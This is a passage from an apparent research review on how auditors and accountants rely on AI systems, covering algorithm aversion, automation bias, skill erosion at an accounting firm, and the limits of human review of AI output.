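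A firm could also tell auditors how accurate a system has been. The dissertation *Through the Looking Glass* (Watson, 2024) reported that participants relied more on an AI tool when they knew its past reliability. Explaining how it worked had no significant effect, though the study may have had too few participants to detect one.

The benefit of disclosing an accuracy rate may depend on the type of decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from reporting decisions, such as what value to disclose for it. They asked 410 members of the American public to imagine owning a house and value it, either to decide whether to sell it or to report its value on a business loan application. Participants then received a valuation 6% below their own, from an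 estate agent or an online algorithm. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price.

For the loan application, showing the accuracy rate raised the average weight of advice for the estate agent from 0.58 to 0.79 but barely changed the algorithm's, which was 0.72 without the rate and 0.70 with it. But for the decision to sell, showing the rate raised the algorithm's average weight from 0.53 to 0.65. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that are inaccurate, and forgive a person for these errors more readily than an algorithm.

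A simpler possibility is that the algorithm's weight on the loan application was already 0.72, so it had less room to rise. That weight also shows appreciation of the algorithm, because people who saw no accuracy rate gave more weight to the algorithm than to the agent. In a follow-up experiment, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate. A finance director might similarly want to tell lenders that a valuation came from a neutral system. But the participants were not finance directors, and the loan application made them feel only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44).

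### Systems that learn

Accountants have a reason to prefer software that applies the same rules every month, since it is easier to document than a system that revises its own method. But fixed rules may work poorly when conditions change. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) tested which consideration matters more to auditors.

In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of seven and a half years' experience reviewed an oil and gas company's patent on drilling technology. The company had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system recommended reducing it by a further $10.5 million. The system either learned from new information or used fixed methods. Auditors also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which either followed a steady path or fluctuated and diverged.

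When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million with the learning system and $4.97 million with the fixed one, a difference of borderline significance (one-tailed p = 0.06). When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.74 million with the learning system and $6.73 million with the fixed one, a difference well within the range of chance.

A second experiment had a similar result. In it, 145 people with business degrees, recruited online, estimated the patent's value before seeing a figure 20% lower from the system. Under high uncertainty, they gave the learning system a weight of 0.75 and the fixed one 0.63. Under low uncertainty, the weights were 0.62 and 0.64. Participants also reported more trust in the learning system under high uncertainty than under low, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

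Uncertainty had somewhat different effects in the two experiments. Among the auditors, it seemed mainly to reduce reliance on the fixed system, while among the online participants it increased reliance on the learning system. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results show which type of machine people prefer but cannot demonstrate algorithm aversion.

The system's estimates were the same whichever label it carried. In Gies Business's *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Ulla draws the practical lesson that the way a firm describes a system can significantly influence how people rely on it. A vendor with a poor product can use the same lesson. Calling software "adaptive" may make an auditor more willing to use it without giving her any evidence that its figures are right. The same applies to any method of encouraging acceptance that doesn't also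 help people recognise bad advice.

### When the advice threatens the adviser's reader

Auditors may also resist AI because of what it implies about their skills. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments with highly experienced auditors. The participants ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills, and ranked advanced data analytics and IT, which their employers were promoting, among their weakest.

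Before the audit task, some auditors wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. All then assessed a discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value. A lower rate produces a higher value. For example, $10 million due in ten years is worth about $4.6 million today at 8% and about $6.1 million at 5%. The client's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist criticised it in the same terms in every version of the task. The versions differed only in how much the specialist used AI, from low to high.

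Auditors who had written about their weaknesses discounted the advice when it relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strengths did not. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute (Moone, 2026, *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues infer that many experienced auditors already feel threatened before anyone reminds them of their weaknesses.

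This reading is plausible, and the setting was better controlled than most. The researchers collected answers on paper, in person, from auditors at several major firms in the Netherlands. But the result doesn't show that identity is the main reason auditors distrust AI at work. Peecher and colleagues cite a Caseware survey in which 88% of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgment. Some of those auditors may be protecting their self-respect, while others may have seen a junior colleague paste in a wrong answer from an AI tool. A writing exercise would help only the first group, and it could do harm if it made the second group less wary.

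In this experiment, the specialist warned that the client's rate was too generous, so auditors who discounted the warning were being less sceptical of the client, not more cautious. The same was true at Heartland National. Distrust of an AI system benefits management when the system challenges management.

### Giving auditors input, and the danger of steering

People may accept a system more readily if they have helped to shape its answer. NC State (2025) describes an audit analytics experiment in which auditors used data tests that either they or someone else had developed. Among auditors who inherited a test with a memo explaining its development, 34% followed up a red flag. That share was substantially higher than among those given little explanation, but lower than among auditors who had developed the test themselves.

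Providing input to an AI system is a more limited form of involvement. An auditor might choose which comparable companies it considers, or tell it that a borrower's largest factory has just closed. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for a fair-value estimate. They linked this effect to locus of control, a psychological measure of how far people believe that outcomes depend on their own actions rather than outside forces. Adding an input screen may therefore affect some of a firm's staff differently from others.

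A person's input can improve a recommendation when she knows something the system does not, but it also lets her obtain the recommendation she wanted. Kachelmeier and Messier warned of this in 1990 after studying auditors who used a decision aid, in effect a worksheet that converted their judgments into the number of items to test. The results suggested that auditors chose inputs that would produce a sample size they already had in mind.

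A simplified worksheet shows how easy this is:

sample size = (total value of the account ÷ largest error the auditor can tolerate) × assurance factor

The assurance factor is higher when the auditor needs more certainty from the test. For an account of $6 million, a tolerable error of $150,000 and a factor of 3, the auditor must test 120 invoices. If she has time for only 60, she can decide that she needs less assurance and enter 1.5. Because each input is a matter of judgment, a reviewer would see a sample of 60 that the formula appears to justify, even though the auditor chose the sample size first and then the factor that produced it.

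The 2019 working paper on Heartland National sets aside research on decision aids, arguing that AI systems produce audit evidence by simulating human judgment and decision aids do not. That difference affects whether auditors will follow a system's advice. But auditors can steer any system that accepts input by changing the input and running it again. A language model is easier to steer because the auditor can reword her question as well as change a number.

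Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a related danger, found in a more recent study in which 84 external auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. Those who thought their tool was more sophisticated leaned further towards what they believed their supervisors wanted. Perhaps they felt that a sophisticated tool gave a convenient conclusion more support.

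A high acceptance rate is a poor measure of success when users supply the system's inputs, because an auditor can change hers until she gets an answer she will accept. It would be better for her to record her inputs and reasons before she sees any output, and for the system to keep every run. She could still change an input afterwards, but a reviewer would see, for example, that the sample size had dropped from 120 to 60.

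### When discounting a machine is reasonable

Giving an AI system less weight than a person is sometimes correct, since one adviser may simply be less accurate than another. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the adviser this weight:

weight on the adviser = b² ÷ (a² + b²)

where a is the typical size of the adviser's error and b that of the client's figure. Equal errors give a weight of a half. If the adviser is typically wrong by $20 million and the client by $10 million, the weight falls to a fifth.

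With the structured process, the seniors at Heartland National moved 40% of the way towards the AI system's figure and 71% of the way towards the specialists'. For the formula to justify both weights, the seniors would have had to believe that the AI system's typical error was about 1.9 times the specialists'. With the unstructured process, the ratio is about 1.2. The AI system, Amadeus, was the same in both cases, so a fixed belief that it was less accurate doesn't explain the difference well. Chance might, given how fragile the interaction is. The client's figure was probably biased too, which is a reason to give any independent adviser more weight than the formula suggests.

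The seniors worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the specialists', despite the reassuring descriptions. The interaction remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. Their worry was reasonable in 2019, because auditors had decades of experience with valuation specialists and almost none with AI.

Seeing a machine err can also be a fair reason to distrust it. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted AI evidence more heavily than human evidence. A person who misreads a lease may have been tired, but software tends to repeat its errors, so a single mistake is a better guide to how it will handle the next file. However, a mistake on a lease is a poor guide to how the software handles invoices. Nor does it justify what people in the 2015 work did, which was to ignore a long record in which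 the algorithm did better overall.

An auditor may believe an AI system's evidence and still think it won't convince the client. The seniors at Heartland National rated the AI system's evidence as less likely to persuade management than the specialists' evidence. This belief did not statistically explain the smaller adjustments either, though it was measured crudely, with one question at the end of a case.

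A later experiment suggests that the worry about clients resisting AI evidence may be unfounded. Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes a study by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie of 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, CFOs or controllers. The executives considered a patent's value after receiving a different figure from the auditor. The researchers varied whether the auditor's figure came from a person or an AI system, and whether the fictional company used human specialists or AI for its own reporting.

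Executives at companies that relied on human specialists found AI systems and people almost equally reasonable as sources for the auditor's figure. Executives at companies that used AI moved $1,045,391 further towards the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system than from a person. A company that uses AI to value its own patents has little reason to object when its auditor does too. Auditors may therefore be holding back from relying on AI to avoid an objection that few clients would raise.

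Even if the client does object, the objection gives the auditor no reason to think the error is smaller. Suppose she believes that the bank's profit is overstated by $20 million but expects the client to accept an adjustment of only $11 million on the evidence she has. If she proposes $11 million, she is treating the amount she can negotiate as her estimate of the error. She would do better to ask a human specialist to repeat the calculation, then propose $20 million with both results as support.

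An inspector's objections should be taken more seriously. According to Commerford and Holman, auditing standards require auditors to consider whether a specialist's significant assumptions and methods are appropriate. An auditor cannot do this when an AI system supplies a number without its assumptions, so she is right to give the number little weight until she can examine them. The same applies to a two-paragraph memo from a human valuer that leaves out the assumptions.

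### Imaginary systems and daily users

Only 4% of the seniors in the bank experiment had worked with an AI system on an audit, and they knew Amadeus only by name and from a few paragraphs of description. In 2026 many accountants use AI every day, and nobody knows whether they would treat its evidence as those seniors did. The 2019 working paper allows for change in either direction, since familiarity might make auditors more willing to use a system but would also give them more chances to see it fail.

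Experience also gives people better grounds for a decision. The managers in Commerford and Holman's study finished in about 23 minutes, encountered the system once and never learned whether it was right. A bookkeeper who has used a system for a year might know that it is reliable on packaging invoices but less so on credit notes. If she overrules it on a credit note, she is drawing on her experience of its errors, but a researcher who saw only the rejection could mistake it for prejudice against the system.

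In the study of executives, the researchers decided whether the fictional company used AI. The result shows how executives think a company with AI should respond to an auditor's AI, and their answers may come from a wish to be consistent. The Wisconsin article comes close to claiming that familiarity increases acceptance when it concludes that companies using AI trust it more, but the study provides little evidence of how executives' opinions would change after a year with a real system.

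Hypothetical decisions may differ from real ones more generally. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* cites a preprint by Logg and Schlund (2024) that uses this difference to reconcile findings of algorithm aversion with findings of algorithm appreciation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* draws a similar line between bystanders who evaluate advice and people who must decide whether to follow it. The auditors in these experiments fall between the two groups, because they made a decision but faced no client complaints or inspections as a result.

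Relying on this evidence also carries some risk because so much of it comes from the same few people. Commerford or Ulla worked on the bank experiment and on the studies of explanations, learning systems, reporting decisions and input. This is normal in a young field and makes the cases easier to compare, but it leaves few independent replications.

The distinction between human and machine evidence is becoming less clear. In 2019 a researcher could reasonably ask auditors to choose between a specialist and a system, but today the specialist may well have used a language model to gather data, check a calculation or draft the memo, as in the experiment by Peecher and colleagues. An auditor who discounts AI evidence has to decide how much AI use makes a specialist's valuation suspect, and she may not know how much the specialist used.

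An audit firm could learn more from its own work by randomly sending some estimates to human specialists and others to its AI system, recording the first adjustment each team proposed, and comparing it with both the specialist's figure and the losses that followed. Any difference would be harder to interpret than in the bank experiment because the two sources would no longer provide identical evidence. But the auditors would know the clients and would have already seen the systems succeed and fail.

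## When wrong recommendations are accepted, and what long use does to skill

An auditor who rejects a sound warning from an AI system leaves an error in the accounts, and one who accepts a wrong figure may add a new one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses these usual definitions.

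Suppose an AI accounting system proposes recording a £30,000 machine as a repair expense. If the bookkeeper approves the entry even though the purchase order on her screen describes new equipment, she commits an error of commission. The system also checks bills for duplicates. If a supplier sends one bill twice under slightly different numbers and the system doesn't flag the duplicate, she commits an error of omission by paying both.

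In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, tried generative AI on the audit of a fictional company. The output looked polished, but it left out the possibility that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff meant weak controls. It also presented a long relationship with the auditor as a sign of lower risk. An auditor who adopted the output unchanged would make an error of omission by overlooking the possible control weakness, and an error of commission by accepting the claim about the relationship.

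### Bias or a sensible decision not to check

Accepting a wrong entry doesn't prove that the person was biased. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, 50 of them duplicates, and its software flags 45 of the duplicates. Five remain among the 9,955 unflagged invoices. If each double payment loses £1,000 and each check by a bookkeeper costs £4, checking all the unflagged invoices would cost nearly £40,000 to save £5,000. The bookkeeper is right not to check them, even though she will pay five bills twice.

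Bias is a better explanation when checking takes almost no effort, as with the purchase order that was already on the screen, or when people get a case wrong with the system that they get right without it. For example, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites radiology research in which incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified unaided.

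Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to an adviser. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

### How often accountants accept flawed output

The most useful figure would be the share of accountants, auditors or tax advisers who accept an AI system's output when it is wrong, but such figures are scarce. The closest recent accounting experiment, the audit analytics study mentioned earlier, examined a slightly different question and found that auditors who had inherited a data test were less likely to follow up its red flag for fraud than those who had built it.

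Li, Brazel and colleagues, in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, attribute the difference to a lack of psychological ownership, meaning that auditors who inherited the test did not feel it was theirs. Other people, not an AI system, had built the test, and it had worked, so nobody accepted a wrong answer. The result still suggests that auditors do less with an analysis they receive ready-made, as they do most AI output.

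An older working paper, *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022), is closer to the subject, but its summary gives no acceptance rate. Peters predicted that auditors would use cues from automated tools instead of searching carefully for information. His findings fit the prediction, as auditors who relied on automation were less sceptical.

Two conference papers describe research at an earlier stage. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment in which experts read AI explanations that contain the same planted logical error but differ in fluency. It presents the design and expected contributions, but no results. *Generative Ai In Knowledge Work* (Mayer, Schlögl and Castello, 2026) reports a pre-study in which knowledge workers wrote with and without AI, then rated their confidence and sense of responsibility. It reports significant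 initial differences, but the participants were not accountants, and the ratings do not show whether anyone accepted a mistake.

The evidence on tax has a similar gap. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* compares reliance on AI and on certified public accountants, but the participants are taxpayers who prepare their own returns. A tax adviser should be better at recognising bad advice and is accountable to clients.

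Surveys suggest that many people know about the risk and still don't check. ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, reported in March that 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which about 81% of respondents were very or somewhat confident in their AI results. When asked how often they found errors, 28.4% said "not very often" and 3.4% said never. Those answers could mean that the output was good or that the respondents hadn't looked closely. The article also cites a McKinsey survey of organisations using generative AI, in which only 27% of respondents said employees reviewed all the output before using it.

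The best figures on how often people accept wrong recommendations come from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong ratings reduced the share that inexperienced readers got right from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share that very experienced readers got right from 82.3% to 45.5%. An accountant coding an invoice can usually settle the matter by opening the purchase order, but a radiologist has no such document to check. A controller judging a default rate is in a position more like the radiologist's.

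### Why wrong output gets through

Polished text may lead people to overestimate the reasoning behind it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, sometimes with citations. An accounting reviewer may have learned to treat a muddled memo as a sign of a careless preparer, but a language model's memo would be clearly written even if it analysed the wrong lease. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* makes the related complaint that firms designed their reviews to catch human mistakes, such as misjudgments and incorrect calculations.

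A ready answer is more attractive when time is short or when changing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as AI output when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In accounting software, accepting a suggested code often takes one click, while rejecting it means finding another code and perhaps typing a reason.

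A pre-filled answer may influence people whether or not it comes from AI. Audit firms sometimes fill in this year's workpapers with last year's choices. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes those choices as defaults that take effect unless the auditor replaces them, and that make ratings less accurate for risks that have changed.

A run of correct outputs is a good reason to check less, but only if the person would have noticed an error. A bookkeeper who carefully checks 300 codes and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If another checks 50 and approves the other 250 at a glance, she has good evidence on only those 50, and an error rate of almost 6% is still possible, even though she also remembers 300 codes without a problem.

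A firm's endorsement of an AI tool can also discourage staff from checking its output. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an organisation which treats AI as authoritative may signal that oversight is unnecessary. Some support comes from the experiment on 84 external auditors described earlier, in which a tool that seemed sophisticated swayed their judgment. Accounting Today reports that the effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been paying too little attention to signs of misstatement. Auditors apparently respond to what their superiors seem to want, and they may infer some of this from the firm's decision to buy an expensive tool.

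### Technology dominance

Accounting researchers studied these problems long before language models existed. In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to a case, but about a decade later they had almost entirely abandoned them. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why, and to predict when such systems would help or harm decisions. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the original propositions and adds to them.

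The theory defines reliance as letting the system's processes and outputs enter one's own decision, to any degree. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely more. Experienced people rely more when the task is complex, when they know the system well and when it seems to approach the problem as an expert would. Arnold and Sutton called this last condition cognitive fit.

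The effect of relying on a system depends on whether the user's expertise matches the system's. Arnold and Sutton expected experts who rely on a matched system to decide better, because the expert and the system can correct each other. Novices struggle to gather and interpret the information the system needs, and they can't judge whether its answer is reasonable. For example, a junior auditor might misread a lease and describe a half-empty warehouse as fully let. The system would then overvalue the collateral, and she wouldn't know enough about warehouses to find the value odd.

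The extension tries to explain how this harm develops. Sutton and colleagues propose that novices put their effort into operating the system and so learn little about the underlying decision. Restrictive systems, which lead users through fixed steps, make this worse. Experts who trust a system gradually stop taking part if it lets them opt out, and a long enough break from practice moves them back towards the novice's position, so they lose the protection their expertise gave them.

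The theory predicts that, over the long run, individuals lose skill and the profession's knowledge grows more slowly, partly because people stop discussing how to do the work better.

Many tests support the short-term predictions:

- In tax work, novices made harmful decisions in response to certain system prompts, while experienced people took the prompts in without overreacting.
- Among insolvency professionals, a system increased bias in novices' decisions but helped experts to temper theirs.
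- In a 2011 study by Seow, users of a more restrictive system for assessing internal controls missed more of the weaknesses it had not prompted them to consider.

Seow's result is a direct accounting example of omission, though it came from a decision aid of an older kind.

Other results are mixed. Hampton's 2005 experiment set out to test all four influences on reliance and supported three. It couldn't test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant claimed to know the system well. Williams (2020) found support for all four in more than 100,000 credit risk assessments, but measured the complexity of the decision aid instead of the task. Another study found that experts relied on a system to some degree without looking at the explanations it offered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they judge how well its method fits their own.

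Sutton and colleagues also concede that recent support for the prediction that experts decide better with a matched system is more questionable. They attribute this to systems that do not let the expert collaborate. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the disappointing results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

*AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, gives a more reassuring view, based on interviews with 14 people, mostly audit partners and managers. The interviewees described narrow tools, controlled use and training for junior staff, and said that firms did not generally make AI tools compulsory. However, an audit manager who chose not to use a tool had to explain why, so the choice may be less free than it sounds. Half of the interviewees were partners, who have an interest in describing their firms as careful and might not notice if junior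 staff lost skills.

Evidence from junior staff is less reassuring. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite research in which restrictive audit systems appeared to hamper accountants' learning early in their careers. In another study by Dowling and Leech, novice auditors felt they were better than their predecessors because the system made tasks easy to complete. Completing tasks easily with the system is weak evidence that they could have done the audit without it.

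### An accounting firm that lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss of a skill at one workplace. The researchers interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which the researchers gave the pseudonym AccComp. They had gone there to study automation in general, and discovered the problem when experienced accountants said they were struggling with a basic task.

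The task was accounting for fixed assets such as machinery and buildings. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over several years, and the amounts for the accounts and for tax can differ. For example, a company might depreciate a €100,000 machine by €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, it has deducted €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 for tax, a difference of €23,750. Someone has to track such differences for every asset, or the books will eventually no longer reconcile and nobody will know where the mismatch began.

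Until 2008 AccComp's staff did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialist program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. The accountants entered prices and depreciation methods, and the program calculated the rest, reflected changes in the law and produced reports laid out like the official tax form. It could also explain its calculations. AccComp appointed one accountant as key user, who attended outside training and was supposed to keep colleagues' knowledge up to date.

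FAMSyst worked almost perfectly, and the accountants gradually stopped following what it was doing and rarely opened its explanations. They also stopped keeping up with the rules, and one remembered losing interest during internal training because the software already took care of the content. They stopped examining the reports too, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax agency asked questions, one accountant pasted in the answers that FAMSyst suggested.

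In 2015 managers decided to replace several programs, including FAMSyst, with a single system that had no fixed-asset functions. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the key user, unhappy with the decision, soon left. Some months later the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The staff hadn't known that FAMSyst recorded depreciation differences, so nobody had recorded them after the switch. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to trace the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports.

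The accountants regained their skills slowly. They studied old client records and the FAMSyst manual to work out how the program had reached its figures. They also read the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote their own manuals. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

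Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the decline in skill as a cycle. A burdensome task leads people to rely on automation, which relieves the burden. Because nothing goes wrong, they become complacent and pay less attention, so their skill declines. The task would then be harder to do by hand than before, which makes the automation more necessary. In a second cycle, automation improves the firm's performance, so managers see no need to enforce training, and skills decline further.

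The case is unusual because the FAMSyst output that the accountants accepted was correct, and the errors came after the system was gone. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other, and AccComp had overdependence with very little over-reliance.

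It was also not clearly irrational for the staff to stop checking. The error rate was near zero, so stopping was the right choice under the earlier rule for deciding when a review is worthwhile. But that rule includes only the errors a review might catch, not the practice the reviewer gets, which proved quite valuable when the firm changed its software.

One firm's history can't show how common this is. The researchers inferred lost skill from interviews and later errors, since nobody had tested the accountants in 2008. Two of the accountants had joined around the time FAMSyst arrived, so they had never learned some of the finer points they lacked. FAMSyst also seems to have been closer to fixed-rule automation than to the AI systems now on sale. A less reliable system might keep its users more alert because they would see its mistakes. According to the researchers' model, though, reliability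 and the ability to handle complex work both encourage reliance, so better AI would increase the danger.

### Motivation in the next task

Automation could also affect work that people still do themselves. In their proposal to the PCAOB, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that watching AI do audit work reduces auditors' autonomous motivation, the willingness to do something by choice. They expect auditors to feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and as a result to show worse judgment in a later task.

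In the first experiment, junior auditors would examine a bank's loan-loss allowance. One group would do the steps themselves. The other would document the outcome after seeing a tool like ChatGPT do most of the steps. Both groups would spend the same time and handle about the same number of loans, then answer questions about their motivation.

In the second experiment, planned for more senior auditors, participants would also assess another client's allowance, this time without AI. Management's projections would be too optimistic. Some signs of this would be easy to see, while others would require combining several pieces of information. Before this task, half the participants would rank reasons for finding audit work rewarding, to revive their motivation. If the ranking helped mainly those who had watched the AI, low motivation would be a likely cause of any weaker work. Lack of practice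 on the first client could also explain it, but ranking reasons shouldn't do much to make up for that.

Their document is a registered report proposal, which fixes the design before data collection, so it contains predictions but no findings. They planned to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment, which leaves 30 in each of the second experiment's four groups. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. A null result would not rule out a smaller loss of judgment that could still matter across thousands of audits.

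### How this fits with the evidence of aversion

The audit seniors at Heartland National gave an AI system's evidence too little weight, which seems to contradict the findings above. Some of the conflict comes from how researchers design their experiments. As the weight-of-advice example showed, the same move towards a recommendation can be too large or too small, depending on the correct figure. An experiment can therefore detect over-reliance only if some of the advice is bad, and it also needs some sound advice to detect under-reliance.

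Aversion also depends on how a person treats advice from one source compared with another. If an auditor gave wrong advice a weight of 0.7 when it came from a person and 0.4 when it came from a machine, she would be averse to the machine but still rely on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in one design, with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. It counted a case as automation bias when a participant abandoned an initial answer for an incorrect AI recommendation, which happened in no more than 9% of cases in either group. The design captured only errors of commission, and the participants identified objects rather than valuing loans, but accounting researchers could use the same method.

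The results also depend on who takes part in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. The auditors in the aversion experiments were also professionals. Expertise is the explanation tested most directly, since several accounting experiments compared novices with experienced people. It doesn't fully explain the results, because very experienced radiologists still followed wrong ratings on mammograms.

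*Trusting the Tool* cites research outside accounting in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In other studies, explanations increased over-reliance. Quoting a lease clause with its page number makes an AI system's answer easy to check, whereas a paragraph defending a 3% default rate does little to help someone verify the rate.

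Familiarity with an algorithm can reduce people's aversion to it for good reason, but it can also lead them to stop checking its work. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted share prices. Over repeated trials, they learned that an algorithm that was right 70% of the time did better than they did, and they soon adopted it. At AccComp, seven years of good results led people to stop checking the system's work. The experiment on financial executives doesn't settle which effect is more likely, because it did not follow anyone through years of use.

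Another possible explanation is that people tend to keep whatever figure is already in front of them. At Heartland National, that was the bank's figure, and the AI system contradicted it. In most accounting software, the AI system supplies the figure, and a person who disagrees has to change it. The same reluctance to change an existing figure would look like aversion to AI in the first setting and automation bias in the second. The Heartland experiment can't test this explanation because the AI system contradicted the client's figure in every version. A suitable test would have the AI system support the client's figure in half the cases and contradict it in the other half, with the system wrong equally often in both.

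## Whether human review makes delegation safe

Companies usually respond to the risk of wrong output by having a person review it. Since reviewers may reject sound recommendations and accept wrong ones, this doesn't automatically make the accounts more accurate. The argument for relying on a reviewer has five premises:

1. She has information that the AI accounting system lacks.
2. She has time to use it.
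3. She can tell right output from wrong.
4. She is willing to overrule the system.
5. She has the power to overrule it.

If all five conditions hold for a wrong entry, she corrects it. But even if each holds for 90% of wrong entries, independently of the others, she corrects only about 59% of them (0.9^5).

### Information and time

A reviewer may know facts that are missing from the system's data. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. Similarly, a controller may have heard that a borrower is about to lose its largest customer, though no document records it yet.

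Many reviewers, however, have less information than the system does. A manager who approves a journal entry using only the AI's output adds no information. Reviewers also can't check an entry that the system failed to make. COSO describes an accounting team that used generative AI to record expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system left out the monthly expense. The team noticed only when it compared the month's figures with what it expected. A check of every proposed entry could easily have missed the omission.

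AI produces entries faster than people can review them. At five minutes each, 1,000 entries take 83 hours to review, or more than two working weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. It cites an estimate that peer reviewers for two computer science conferences in 2025 missed at least two probably invented references in about one in 20 accepted papers.

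In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught more errors when it could check more of the original figures. The model reviewed drafts based on company statements, some with planted errors, and could look up the original figures one line at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. This is not direct evidence about people, who also get tired and misread things, but a person who opens no documents is unlikely to do much better than the model did without lookups.

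### Telling right output from wrong

People seem to notice slips more easily than misjudgments. *AI Output Quality Governance* describes an experiment, apparently the one with 2,784 participants mentioned earlier, in which people checked data that AI had extracted from corporate reports. They caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of conceptual errors, such as data in the wrong category. Trained accountants might do better, but accounting decisions can also contain conceptual errors, such as recording a repair as equipment.

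A reviewer improves accuracy only if she fixes more errors than she introduces. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 entries right. She corrects four of the five wrong entries, but also replaces six of the right ones with wrong ones. She has judged 93 of the 100 entries correctly, but her review has lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%.

The broadest evidence on this problem is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

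The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations tended to lose performance on decisions and gain on creating content. Approving an invoice code is a decision, while drafting an accounting memo with AI is closer to creating content.

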